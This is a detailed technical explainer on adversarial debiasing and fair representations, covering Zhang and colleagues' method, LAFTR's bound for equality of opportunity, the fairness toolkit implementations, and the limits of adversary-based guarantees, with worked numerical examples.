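The model marked 195 more women as high earners, but 193 of them were actually low earners. Among the women it marked as high earners, the share who really were fell from 73% to 51%. Women accounted for 191 of the 249 additional errors overall, although they make up only a third of the test records.

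Equality of opportunity would not have required the false positive rates to match, which can allow higher accuracy. Rejecting a random 13% of the men whom the ordinary model marked as high earners would equalize the true positive rates exactly and leave an accuracy of 84.9%. Under equalized odds, the same kind of random correction could reach at most 83.6%, about a point below the adversarial model. (Both figures assume that the correction is fitted to these same test records.) The experiment therefore does not measure how much accuracy would be lost by using an adversary for equality of opportunity.

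Zhang and colleagues did not run that version. They describe it only in one bullet point and a footnote that refers readers to Beutel and colleagues for a full discussion.

The paper reports that neither remaining gap is statistically significant, with p-values of 0.62 for the true positive rates and 0.25 for the false positive rates. But the 1.1-point gap in true positive rates has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the data are also compatible with a gap of 5 points. The paper presents only one trained model of each kind, so it does not show how much the results vary between runs.

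The same paper's comparison with Beutel and colleagues is hard to interpret because the starting models are so different. Before any adversary was added, the model in the new experiment missed 45% of high-earning women, while the earlier one is listed as missing 7%.

### Attempts to reproduce it

Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, simplified the method by leaving out the projection. They trained a network to predict reoffending from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, with race as the protected attribute and α = 1. All figures are for a test set of 2,213 Black and white defendants:

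| | Gap in share rated high-risk | Gap in false negative rate | Gap in false positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 18 points | 22 points | 17 points | 68% |
| Network without adversary | 21 points | 27 points | 15 points | 70% |
| Network with adversary | 2 points | 2 points | 1 point | 70% |

The gap in false negative rates is the same as the TPR gap. The adversary nearly eliminated it without reducing accuracy at the chosen threshold, although the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking quality across all thresholds, fell from 0.72 to 0.70. With this many defendants, the margin of error on the TPR gap is about six points.

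The projection was evidently not necessary here. But the adversary behind these results received only the model's log-odds, without the true label, so training with it promoted demographic parity. All three gaps could be small together because the base rates are not very far apart. If they differ by 12 points, as in the COMPAS figures given earlier, a model with 70% accuracy and exact equalized odds would label the two groups high-risk at rates only about five points apart. Wadsworth and colleagues also tried using a hidden layer as the adversary's input, but that version was less stable and needed more tuning.

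CDEI, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, tested its own implementation on the Adult dataset and had less success with equalized odds. For demographic parity, the gap in acceptance rates fell from 19.3 to 2.5 points, while accuracy fell from 85.3% to 83.4%. For equalized odds, its measure of the difference between the sexes fell only from 12.8 to 9.4 points, with an accuracy of 84.9%. Deleting the sex column reduced the same measure to 7.4 points at the same accuracy. On artificial recruiting data, the adversary increased the violation of equalized odds from 8.8 to 11.9 points.

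CDEI attributes its weak result to the instability of adversarial training and to the model, unlike the adversary, not receiving the labels of the people it scores. Its implementation also trained without an adversary at first and then switched the fairness term on suddenly, whereas the original schedule strengthened it step by step. The result may therefore reflect this implementation more than the method, but it does suggest that the published Adult result is not easy to repeat.

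### Software

Two widely used fairness toolkits include the method. Fairlearn's version offers demographic parity, which is the default, and equalized odds, but not equality of opportunity. Under equalized odds, the adversary receives the label Y as a separate input, so it can use Y whatever the score is. The user supplies both networks or specifies their layers, and α defaults to 1.

Fairlearn's guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, warns that training is difficult and can lead to "mode collapse", in which the model gives nearly everyone the same answer. It recommends low learning rates and networks with a single hidden layer. Its first example, which aims for demographic parity on Adult with a fixed α, produces a model that gives one label, evidently low income, to 98% of women and 48% of men. The second example uses a growing α and a shrinking step size, as in the original paper. The gap falls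 from 49 to 13 points but reverses direction, with the label now going to 74% of women and 87% of men. The second example's code was supposed to stop training once the gap was below 3 points and accuracy was above 80%, but the final model does not meet that target.

AIF360, a toolkit from IBM, lets the user set α, the weight of the adversary's loss, but not the fairness criterion. By default, α is fixed at 0.1. A newer version of the class, compatible with scikit-learn, also offers the √t schedule.

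Sources disagree about which criterion this implementation enforces. CDEI writes that it can handle only demographic parity. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a collection of standardized descriptions of fairness methods, also lists version 0.6.1 under demographic parity. But in the source code of release 0.2.3, AIF360 gives the adversary the inputs s, sY and s(1 − Y), as in the equalized-odds experiment. These accounts may be compatible because the adversary has no input for Y alone. It formally receives the label, but with sharpened scores a model can fully defeat it only by satisfying demographic parity.

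A test on Adult fits this explanation. Mervič (2023), in *Orange Fairness*, ran the AIF360 implementation through the data-analysis program Orange. Without the adversary, the share marked as high earners was 17.8 points lower for women than for men. With it, the women's share was 0.8 points higher. But the women's true positive rate went from 12.7 points below the men's to 34.3 points above, which made the violation of equality of opportunity almost three times as large.

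Release 0.2.3 of AIF360 also changes the projection by applying it to each array of weights separately, whereas the original rule treats all weights as one long vector. This removes more of the task gradient than necessary. The extreme case is the output bias, the constant that the network adds to everyone's log-odds. Its array has a single entry, so the projection removes its whole task gradient, and only the term that works against the adversary can change it.

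A third implementation is *adversarial_bias_mitigator* in AllenNLP, a language-processing library. Its adversary receives only the model's predictions, which corresponds to demographic parity. The documentation recommends small initial adversary weights, so that the predictor does not adapt too closely to a poor adversary. It also recommends a higher learning rate for the adversary if the predictor becomes too good at hiding the attribute.

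| Software | True label in the adversary's input | Criterion | Default α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Only for equalized odds | Demographic parity or equalized odds | 1 |
| AIF360 | Yes, but only multiplied by the sharpened score (release 0.2.3) | No choice; in practice close to demographic parity | 0.1 |
| AllenNLP | No | Demographic parity | 1 |

None of the three offers equality of opportunity as an option. A developer who wants it has to change the training code to restrict the adversary's loss to records with Y = 1.

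## How does LAFTR make a representation fair for later users?

The adversary of Zhang and colleagues protects only one model's score. This is not enough for an organisation that shares the representation H, because each recipient will train its own model on H. Madras and colleagues designed LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations) for this case.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) consider a data owner who sells data to prediction vendors, who then sell predictions to third parties such as advertisers. The owner doesn't know what each vendor will predict. The slides for their conference talk, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferrable Representations*, give the example of vendors who target disadvantaged groups with advertisements for worse credit or lower-paying jobs. An indifferent vendor maximizes accuracy and ignores fairness, while a hostile one tries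 to treat the groups as differently as possible. If neither can build an unfair classifier on the representation H, nobody has to monitor the vendors or trust them.

### Four networks and one objective

LAFTR has the same four networks as Edwards and Storkey's system. The encoder f turns X and A into H, and the decoder k reconstructs X from H and A. The classifier g predicts Y from H, as an indifferent vendor would, and the adversary $a_\phi$ predicts A from H, as a hostile vendor would. What is new is the adversary's objective, which has a version for each fairness criterion. In the notation used here, the whole system solves

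$$\min_{f,g,k}\;\max_{\phi}\;\;\alpha\,L_Y+\beta\,L_X+\gamma\,G$$

$L_Y$ is the classifier's loss, $L_X$ is the decoder's reconstruction error, and G is the adversary's gain, which is larger when the adversary predicts A better. Adding G therefore has the same effect as subtracting the adversary's loss in the earlier methods.

Training alternates between the adversary and the other three networks. In the experiments, each side took one step per batch of 64 records.

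The weights α, β and γ set the balance between accuracy, reconstruction and fairness. An owner who knows which label the vendors will predict can set β to zero. Otherwise, the owner needs the decoder, because without it the adversary would remove from H everything that doesn't help to predict Y. The decoder receives A separately, so H can omit the group and still allow a good reconstruction.

In the experiments, the encoder also received A. Under that design, the owner must know the group of each person whose representation it releases, though vendors don't need to.

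### Why not cross-entropy?

For equality of opportunity, the adversary's gain is

$$G=1-E\big[\,|a_\phi(H)-0|\;\big|\;Y=1,A=0\big]-E\big[\,|a_\phi(H)-1|\;\big|\;Y=1,A=1\big]$$

This is one minus the adversary's average absolute error in each group. Since the adversary's answer lies between 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to

$$G=E[a_\phi(H)\mid Y=1,A=1]-E[a_\phi(H)\mid Y=1,A=0]$$

An adversary that makes the same prediction for everyone has a gain of 0, and one that always identifies the group has a gain of 1. For demographic parity, the expression omits the condition Y = 1. For equalized odds, the gain is the sum of the expressions for Y = 1 and Y = 0, and the adversary also takes Y as an input.

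The loss is "group-normalized" because each group's average counts equally, whatever the group's size. If the groups had the same proportions as in the Adult test records, each high-earning woman would count 5.5 times as much as each high-earning man. Ordinary cross-entropy gives every person the same weight.

Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a representation that has only two values. Their example concerns demographic parity, but it works equally well if all the people in it are reliable borrowers. With 1,000 of them, the numbers are:

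| | First group (A = 0) | Second group (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H = 0 | 920 | 30 |
| H = 1 | 30 | 20 |

A vendor that lends only when H = 1 accepts 3.2% of the first group and 40% of the second, a TPR gap of 36.8 points. Under cross-entropy, the best adversary outputs the second group's true share at each value of H, 3% for H = 0 and 40% for H = 1. Both shares are below one half, so its best prediction for everybody is "first group", which reveals no difference between the groups. Under the group-normalized loss, the best adversary predicts "second group" whenever H = 1, and its gain is 0.368, equal to the vendor's TPR gap.

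The example overstates the problem a little, because rounding the adversary's outputs to guesses discards information that training would use. The cross-entropy adversary's unrounded outputs still differ between the two values of H, which lowers its loss from 0.199 to 0.167. Training against it therefore still pushes the encoder to hide the group, but only weakly, because unequal group sizes dampen the cross-entropy signal as they did on Adult. If the two groups were equally large, the loss would fall by 0.115 instead of 0.032. The group-normalized loss avoids this dependence on group size.

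The group-normalized penalty also shrinks in proportion to the gap, whereas the cross-entropy penalty shrinks with its square. In the earlier example, where narrowing the gap added 0.001 to the prediction loss per point, cross-entropy with λ = 1 left a gap of about 8 points. With the group-normalized penalty and α = 1, each point of the gap adds 0.01γ to the total loss, so minimizing that loss closes the gap completely for any γ above 0.1, provided the adversary is always optimal.

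Such an adversary is harder to train. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that gradient methods can struggle with the absolute loss and leave open whether another loss might work better. One cause is that the adversary's output flattens near 0 and 1. If it assigns 99% probability to the wrong group, the gradient that should correct it is about 100 times smaller than under cross-entropy. The encoder has a similar problem, because the best adversary outputs 0 or 1 almost everywhere, so small changes in H barely affect the adversary's gain.

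### The bound for equality of opportunity

Madras and colleagues prove that the best adversary's gain limits the unfairness of every classifier built on the representation H. They give proofs for demographic parity and equalized odds and note that the proof for equality of opportunity is similar.

Let $D_0$ and $D_1$ be the distributions of H among people with Y = 1 in the two groups. A vendor's classifier accepts some set S of representation values and refuses the rest. Its true positive rate in the first group is $D_0(S)$, the probability that a deserving member of that group has a value in S, and in the second group it is $D_1(S)$. The largest gap that any set can produce is the statistical distance between the two distributions, also called total variation distance:

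$$\Delta=\max_S\,\big|D_0(S)-D_1(S)\big|$$

By this definition, no classifier built on H has a TPR gap above Δ.

It remains to show that the best adversary's gain equals Δ. If H takes separate values h, the gain of any adversary is

$$G=\sum_h a_\phi(h)\,\big(D_1(h)-D_0(h)\big)$$

(For continuous representations, an integral replaces the sum.) To make G as large as possible, the adversary should answer 1 at every value that is more common in the second group and 0 everywhere else. If S* is the set of values where it answers 1, the gain is $D_1(S^*)-D_0(S^*)$. No other set has a larger difference in this direction, because it would either leave out positive terms or include negative ones. The largest difference in the other direction belongs to the complement of S*, and it is the same size because each distribution adds up to 1. Therefore

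$$\text{TPR gap of any classifier on }H\;\le\;\Delta\;=\;\max_\phi G$$

The published proofs take a slightly different approach. For any classifier, they construct an adversary that either copies or reverses its decisions, and show that this adversary's gain equals the classifier's gap. The best adversary gains at least as much, so this proves the inequality without calculating Δ.

The bound holds for classifiers of any complexity, all thresholds, and randomized rules. It is tight, because a hostile vendor that accepts exactly the values in S* reaches it. But it applies only to vendors that use H alone. A vendor that also has people's surnames or addresses can combine them with H and exceed the bound.

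### One fair classifier does not make a fair representation

Suppose H takes three values among reliable borrowers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first group and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the second. The statistical distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Different vendors might accept different values:

| Values accepted | TPR, first group | TPR, second group | TPR gap |
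|---|---|---|---|
| Middle only | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| First and third | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| First only | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Third only | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Middle and third | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

If the owner's own classifier accepts only the middle value, it satisfies equality of opportunity exactly. An adversary that receives only this classifier's decisions gets no information about the group, so it does not push the encoder to change H. But a later vendor who accepts only the third value has a gap of 20 points. An adversary that receives H would detect the difference by predicting "second group" for the third value, with a gain of 0.2.

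Madras and colleagues observe that an adversary limited to outputs is not really needed. With only the decision Ŷ as input, and only reliable borrowers in its data, it has four pure strategies. It can answer 0 for everyone, answer 1 for everyone, copy Ŷ, or reverse it. The first two have no gain, and the better of the other two has a gain equal to the TPR gap. If the adversary is optimal, training therefore minimizes

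$$\alpha\,L_Y+\gamma\,\big|\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1\big|$$

when β = 0. The bank could compute this gap from the training records and add it to the loss directly, as several non-adversarial methods do.

To allow gradient training, LAFTR replaces the decision with the classifier's output R, treated as the probability of accepting a person. The penalty then becomes the difference between groups in mean R among positives, which can be zero even when a bank that applies a fixed threshold to R has a large TPR gap. An adversary that receives R and can respond to any pattern in it is stronger, as long as it uses R as more than a probability of acceptance.

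The three possible inputs therefore lead to different guarantees, all of them for people with Y = 1 and an optimal adversary with LAFTR's gain:

| Adversary's input | Largest possible gain | Who is covered when the gain is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Ŷ | The model's TPR gap | Anyone who uses these decisions |
| Score R | Statistical distance between the groups' scores | Anyone who applies a threshold or another rule to the score |
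| Representation H | Statistical distance between the groups' representations | Anyone who trains a classifier on H |

The gain can only grow from one row to the next. An adversary that receives Ŷ is enough for a bank that will use one model at one threshold, but an owner who releases H needs an adversary that receives H.

### Trade-offs on Adult

The experiments on the Adult dataset simulate both parties. The owner trains an encoder with the adversary, freezes it, and discards the other networks. A vendor then trains a new classifier, with no fairness term, on the encoder's output for people the encoder was not trained on. The experimenters measure the classifier's accuracy and its gaps between men and women on test records.

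Madras and colleagues repeated this for values of γ between 0.1 and 4 and for three versions of the adversary, one for each fairness criterion. They plotted only the models that no other model beat on both accuracy and fairness. When they required small gaps, the adversary trained for a given criterion tended to produce the most accurate models under that criterion. Elsewhere the ranking was inconsistent, which they attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

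Accuracy fell only slightly for the two criteria that use the true label. The plot for equality of opportunity covers gaps from about 1 to 8 points and accuracies from about 83.6% to 85.0%, while accuracy in the plot for demographic parity falls to about 80%. Any accuracy advantage of one adversary over another on equality of opportunity is therefore at most about 1.5 points, and usually less.

It is unclear whether the equality-of-opportunity curve describes people with Y = 0 or Y = 1. The paper defines the gap on Y = 0, which in the usual coding of Adult means people earning $50,000 or less, so the curve would show differences in false positive rates. The slides present the same curve but define equality of opportunity on Y = 1. The instructions that Madras, Creager and colleagues published with their code describe the two training stages but don't mention the label.

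The size of the gaps doesn't show which definition the curve uses either, because in the ordinary model of Zhang and colleagues, the gap among high earners and the gap among low earners would both fit the plotted range. If the curve uses the paper's definition, it gives no direct evidence about the true positive rates of high-earning women and men.

The choice of label also affects how precisely the experiment could measure a gap. On the standard test records, sampling error is about 0.8 points for the gap among low earners and more than 4 points for the gap among high earners. A difference of one or two points between two curves therefore means little unless the curves show the gap among low earners.

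Three further details limit what the curves can show:

- **Repetition:** According to the paper's appendix, each plotted value is a median over seven classifiers trained on the same encoder. That averages out chance in the vendor's training, but not in the adversarial training, which is the less stable part.
- **Selection:** The experimenters saved the encoder every 50 passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest sum of error and unfairness on validation records. An owner would need labels for the vendor's task to do the same.
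- **Size of the networks:** The adversary had one hidden layer of eight units, and the vendor's classifier only four. A real vendor could train a much larger model and find patterns that neither of these networks could represent.

For demographic parity, the experiments also tested the cross-entropy adversary of Edwards and Storkey, and the group-normalized loss again did better when the gap had to be small. The paper does not compare the two losses for equality of opportunity, where the argument for group normalization is stronger because men outnumber women by more among high earners than in the Adult dataset as a whole.

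### Ten new tasks on health records

The test of transfer used the Heritage Health data, which contain insurance claims and physicians' records for more than 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was age, divided at 70. In training, the label Y was whether a patient's Charlson Index was above zero. The index uses a patient's other illnesses to estimate the risk of death in the next several years. The vendors then had to predict a different label, whether the patient had filed an insurance claim that year for a particular group of medical conditions. Each of the ten most common of 46 such groups was a separate task.

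They set β = 1 and γ = 1, and found that transfer worked better with α = 0, which means the encoder was not trained to predict the Charlson Index. The label still affected training because they used the equalized-odds adversary, which compares age groups among patients with the same label Y. They report similar results for the other two adversaries.

Four other methods served as comparisons. One trained a classifier directly on the original data for each task. The other three, like LAFTR, transferred a representation from a network trained on the Charlson Index. One of these networks was trained without any fairness term, one with a direct fairness penalty, and one with an adversary that received only the network's output and the true label.

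The table gives the violation of equalized odds on each new task, in percentage points. The violation is the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. The codes in the first column are the dataset's own.

| Task | Original data | Transfer, no fairness term | Transfer, direct penalty | Transfer, output-level adversary | LAFTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 37.8 | 28.1 |
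| METAB3 | 51.0 | 57.9 | 43.6 | 47.8 | 43.9 |
| ARTHSPIN | 28.0 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 33.7 | 18.8 |
| NEUMENT | 41.9 | 41.9 | 33.2 | 45.0 | 19.9 |
| RESPR4 | 18.1 | 16.0 | 22.3 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| MISCHRT | 21.7 | 21.3 | 17.1 | 20.6 | 9.5 |
| SKNAUT | 32.4 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 31.5 | 15.5 |
| GIBLEED | 18.9 | 17.6 | 14.1 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| INFEC4 | 10.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| TRAUMA | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
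| Average | 26.1 | 24.4 | 23.2 | 24.9 | 15.8 |

LAFTR was the fairest method on seven of the ten tasks, although its margin on TRAUMA was a tenth of a point. On every task, it was fairer than the classifier trained on the original data. It lost only marginally more accuracy than the other transferred representations.

Madras and colleagues report that LAFTR reduced the violation by an average of about 20% relative to the original data. The figures for the individual tasks give about 41%, and their chart's scale, which runs down to −40%, also fits the larger number. By the same calculation, the other three transferred representations reduced the violation by only 6 to 7%.

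The output-level adversary performed about as well as training with no fairness term. This agrees with the three-valued example, in which a fair classifier uses an unfair representation. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the adversary's input, because LAFTR was trained without the classification term, while an adversary that receives the classifier's output needs a classifier.

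Even with LAFTR, large differences remained on some tasks. On METAB3, the gaps in the two error rates added up to 43.9 points. The published figures combine the two gaps, so they don't show the TPR gap separately. They also don't include a measure of how much the results would vary if the encoder were retrained.

In a further check, a new network trained to predict the age group from each representation was right for 76.1% of patients with LAFTR and 78.4 to 78.7% with the other representations. Always guessing the larger age group would be right for about 74%.

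Accuracy is a poor measure when one group is three times as large as the other, so this result does not establish near-perfect concealment. Suppose the network guesses "smaller group" for half of that group's members and 15% of everyone else. It is then right 76% of the time, yet a vendor who used its guesses as decisions would accept the two groups at rates 35 points apart. From an accuracy of 76.1%, we can conclude only that the statistical distance between the age groups is at least 8 points.

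The equalized-odds adversary, however, allows a representation to reveal some information about age. If older patients more often have a Charlson Index above zero, the representation may reveal age through the index and still satisfy the criterion. To test the guarantee, the fresh network would have to predict age separately among patients with the same index.

### What the guarantee needs

Like the earlier entropy argument, the bound assumes the best possible adversary. Any real adversary's gain is at most Δ, so the gain an owner observes gives only a lower limit on the worst TPR gap, but the owner needs an upper limit. In the three-valued example, an untrained adversary that answers 0.5 for everyone has zero gain, yet a vendor can still reach a gap of 20 points. Madras and colleagues therefore stress that the adversary should be as strong as possible.

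$D_0$ and $D_1$ must also be the distributions of the people the vendor will score. The owner has only a sample, and an encoder can hide the group better in that sample than in other people's records. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, trained LAFTR and several other methods on 20 random samples from each of three datasets, with limits on the gap in acceptance rates. LAFTR could meet the limits on validation records but still had a large probability of exceeding them on test records for the same task.

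They also trained LAFTR on the Charlson Index with sex as the protected attribute and then used its representation to predict age. It broke the limits more often on this new task. Changing the label cannot explain this on its own. Demographic parity doesn't depend on the true label, so the bound for it covers every task on the same population. Some combination of an imperfect adversary and sampling error must be responsible. One caution is that Luo and colleagues trained LAFTR to predict the first label, whereas Madras and colleagues got their best transfer without doing so. (Methods that come with a certificate for new data, such as the one Luo and colleagues propose, address the sampling problem.)

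A vendor's customers may also differ from the owner's. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that for any rule that accepts some people and refuses others, there is a population in which it violates demographic parity almost completely. They construct this population from people in one group whom the rule accepts and people in the other whom it refuses. Real populations are less extreme, but applicants vary between branches, loan sizes and years in ways the owner can't know in advance.

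### Why a new label breaks the proof

For equality of opportunity, the bound also requires the vendor to use the same label Y that was used to train the adversary, because $D_0$ and $D_1$ describe people with Y = 1. A vendor with a new label Y′ must treat people with Y′ = 1 equally, and they may be quite different from the people with Y = 1.

Suppose H takes two values and each group contains 100 people who repaid a first loan. In both groups, 50 of them have H = 1 and 50 have H = 0, so the statistical distance is zero. A second lender now wants to know which of these 200 people would repay a mortgage:

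| | First group: would repay a mortgage | Second group: would repay a mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| H = 0 | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Across both groups, 60% of the people with H = 1 would repay, compared with 40% of those with H = 0. An indifferent lender who maximizes accuracy therefore accepts everyone with H = 1 and rejects everyone else. The lender's true positive rate is 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, although the representation was perfectly fair for the original label.

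Lechner and colleagues prove that no representation can both allow perfect prediction of the labels in two different tasks and guarantee equalized odds for every classifier on both. This holds when the tasks share a population and the groups' base rates are unequal in at least one task. (The proof overlooks one trivial exception, a second task that only swaps the first task's positive and negative labels.) If a representation allows perfect prediction of both labels, Y and Y′, then Y′ is itself one of the classifiers that must be fair with respect to Y, and Y must likewise be fair with respect to Y′. The error rates can meet both conditions only if the base rates are equal.

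Equality of opportunity is less restrictive, because it ignores the people with neither label. A classifier that predicts Y′ perfectly has a true positive rate on Y equal to the share of people with Y = 1 who also have Y′ = 1. For both tasks to be fair, this share must be the same in both groups, and so must the share of people with Y′ = 1 who also have Y = 1. For example, in one group of 100 people, 30 have both favourable labels, 20 have only Y = 1 and 10 have only Y′ = 1. In a second group of 100, the numbers are 24, 16 and 8. The base rates for Y are 50% and 40%, yet a representation that consists of just the two labels is perfectly accurate and perfectly fair for both tasks, though real labels may not overlap this evenly.

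*Fair Representation* (2021) takes a more favourable view of such limits, deriving approximate guarantees for several group criteria at once on unknown tasks. These guarantees become exact only when the impossibility theorems' restrictions no longer apply, as when base rates are equal. Otherwise, the representation must lose some predictive usefulness or some fairness.

The good results on the ten health tasks are therefore an empirical finding that the theorem does not predict. They probably depend on how closely the new labels are related to the Charlson Index and on how much age information the encoder removed altogether. Madras and colleagues say it is an open question which tasks fairness can transfer between.

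An owner who knows the vendor's label can avoid the problem by training or checking the representation on it. Luo and colleagues explicitly assume this knowledge when they extend their own guarantee from demographic parity to equality of opportunity. But each new task then needs a new encoder, which removes much of the appeal of a shared representation. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to address this with a model that produces representations without being refitted for each task. The aim is to make H independent of A given Y, as in equalized odds. On census income data from Alabama, its trade-offs between fairness and accuracy were competitive with those of two older methods. The three tasks in that test used the same income data and differed only in the protected attribute (gender, race or age), so they provide little evidence about transfer from one label to another.

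## How far can a model that has beaten its adversary be trusted?

The guarantees described so far assume the best possible adversary and full knowledge of the population. A developer has only one trained adversary and a limited number of records, so a model may still treat the groups differently even if that adversary does no better than chance. The adversary may be too small or too poorly trained to find the information that remains. The two networks may never have converged, in which case the result depends on when training stopped. And a model that treats the groups alike in the sample may not do so in the population.

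### Attacking a finished representation

One way to check an adversary is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict A from H. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on encoders trained with gradient reversal. One task was to predict whether the emojis removed from a tweet were positive or negative, and the other was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned other users before any mentions were removed. The data contained equal numbers of tweets from each group, so a random guess about the author's group was right half the time.

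In the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy in predicting race (which the dataset infers from dialect and location) was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. A new attacker with the same architecture and the same training tweets reached 56.0%. The pattern was similar for the other combinations:

| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, encoder trained without adversary | Attacker's accuracy, encoder trained with adversary |
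|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

If the two groups are the same size and an attacker guesses group membership correctly 56% of the time, a decision rule that follows its guesses accepts the two groups at rates 12 percentage points apart. At 63.1% accuracy, the difference is 26 points.

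Elazar and Goldberg also trained attackers on 90% of the adversary's own training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information was present even in tweets the adversary had trained on, and poor generalization does not explain these results. The adversary probably failed to detect it because the encoder changes at every step of the adversary's training, while an attacker can be trained on a fixed encoder for as many steps as necessary. Rare words also contributed, since the tweets for which attackers most consistently identified the writer's race contained rarer words, which the encoder had fewer chances to adjust.

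An adversary can also be too small. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) trained LAFTR for demographic parity on Adult with its usual adversary of eight hidden units. A network of that size predicted sex from the representation with 72% accuracy, but one with three layers of 200 units reached 85%. For another adversarial method, simple preprocessing of the representation raised accuracy from 50% to 85%.

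A failed attack is weak evidence too, because the attacker may be inadequate. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) hides gender with random noise instead of an adversary. Its system turns a photo of a face into two lists of numbers, one for predicting whether the person is smiling and one for gender. It adds noise to the gender list and then joins the two. An attacker given the joined list predicted gender with 52.1% accuracy, and one with ten hidden layers reached only 52.4%.

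Yet an attacker that received the task list alone reached 68.3% accuracy. The joined list contains the task list, so the best possible attacker on the joined list must do at least as well, and adding layers had not produced that attacker. Averaging 50 noisy versions of the gender list then raised accuracy to 92.5%, because independent noise cancels out. Someone who can submit the same photo repeatedly and collect the representations could do this.

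A model's own decisions can be used to check the attacker. If a model accepts two groups at rates that differ by d, the group can be guessed from its decisions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two groups) of (1 + d)/2. In a second task from Tang and colleagues, the model predicts whether a person has a big nose, and age is the protected attribute. The attacker's balanced accuracy was 53.2%, but the model's acceptance rates differed by 22.9 points between age groups. If both published figures describe the same model, its decisions alone give a balanced accuracy of 61.5%.

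### Recovering the group is different from finding a TPR gap

The attackers above were given data on people with either label, but equality of opportunity concerns only people with Y = 1. Three invented representations show how much the results of the two tests can differ. The groups are the same size, and the attackers' results are balanced accuracies.

| What H contains | Base rates | Best attacker, everyone | Best attacker, Y = 1 only | Largest possible TPR gap |
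|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true label Y | 75% and 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| The true label Y and the group A | 50% and 50% | 100% | 100% | 100 points |
| 1 if Y and A differ, 0 if they match | 50% and 50% | 50% | 100% | 100 points |

In the first row, the attacker can often guess the group because the base rates differ. But everyone with Y = 1 has the same representation, so no classifier that uses it can have a TPR gap. In the second row, a bank that lends according to Y has no gap either, although H reveals the group completely. But a different user of the same H could accept one group and refuse the other.

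The third row is the most dangerous case for an auditor who tests only on the whole population. H is a fair coin flip in both groups, so H alone gives no information about A. But among people who would repay, H is 1 for everyone in the first group (A = 0) and 0 for everyone in the second (A = 1). A rule that accepts people with H = 1 therefore has a true positive rate of 100% in the first group and 0% in the second.

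This example also refutes a proof in the appendix of Elazar and Goldberg that hiding A from everyone guarantees equality of opportunity when all four combinations of label and group are equally common. In that case, hiding A equalizes only the sum of the true and false positive rates, as in the balanced experiments on Adult, not each rate separately.

The face data contain both kinds of mismatch. In the smiling task, the TPR gap between men and women averaged only 0.7 points over three runs, although gender could be recovered almost completely from the representation after averaging. In the nose task, the attacker did little better than chance, but the TPR gap was 17.3 points. An auditor therefore has to measure the gap directly and run any attack on H among people with the favourable label.

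### Training that does not settle

A min-max problem can have a solution that gradient steps never reach. Suppose the number θ describes how strongly a score favours one group, and φ describes how the adversary responds to this. The adversary gains θφ, which it tries to increase while the predictor tries to reduce it. The solution is θ = φ = 0. If both sides move at once with step size η, as under gradient reversal, the updates are

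$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\phi,\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi+\eta\theta$$

Each step multiplies θ² + φ² by 1 + η², so the pair spirals away from the solution. With η = 0.1, it is 1.6 times as far away after 100 steps. If the two sides take turns updating instead, the pair circles the solution at a roughly constant distance. In both cases the adversary's gain repeatedly passes through zero. A developer who stopped training at one of those points would see a defeated adversary, but the score may still favour one group.

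Real networks have other loss terms that can damp such cycles, but their training can also stop at many poor solutions. Balunović and colleagues tested adversarial training on an artificial problem with a perfect solution. Each person has two features. The first group's points cluster around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the second group's around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label is 1 when both features have the same sign. Reversing both signs for the second group makes the two groups' distributions identical and still allows almost perfect prediction of the label. In 100 runs from random starting points, adversarial training rarely produced a representation that hid the group.

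Strengthening the adversary can prevent the predictor from learning. In Elazar and Goldberg's emoji task, using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but the predictor learned nothing during the first five passes through the data. With ten adversaries, Elazar and Goldberg could not train the predictor at all. A single adversary with five times the usual weight also left the predictor's accuracy at chance.

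Beutel and several co-authors met this instability in practice. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019), they describe a classifier in a Google product for which adversarial training was sometimes unstable. They replaced the adversary with a penalty on the absolute correlation between the score and group membership, computed among examples with the favourable label. For two groups it equals

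$$\big|\mathrm{Corr}(R,A\mid Y=1)\big|=\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\;\frac{|m_1-m_0|}{s}$$

Here π is the share of positives with A = 1, $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the groups' mean scores among positives, and s is the standard deviation of all positives' scores. Dividing by s prevents the model from lowering the penalty merely by squeezing everyone's scores closer together. The training program computes the penalty directly from each batch, without training a second network.

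However, the penalty detects fewer differences between groups than a good adversary would, because it is zero whenever the mean scores match. A large TPR gap can then remain at the bank's threshold, as in the earlier example of reliable borrowers with equal mean scores.

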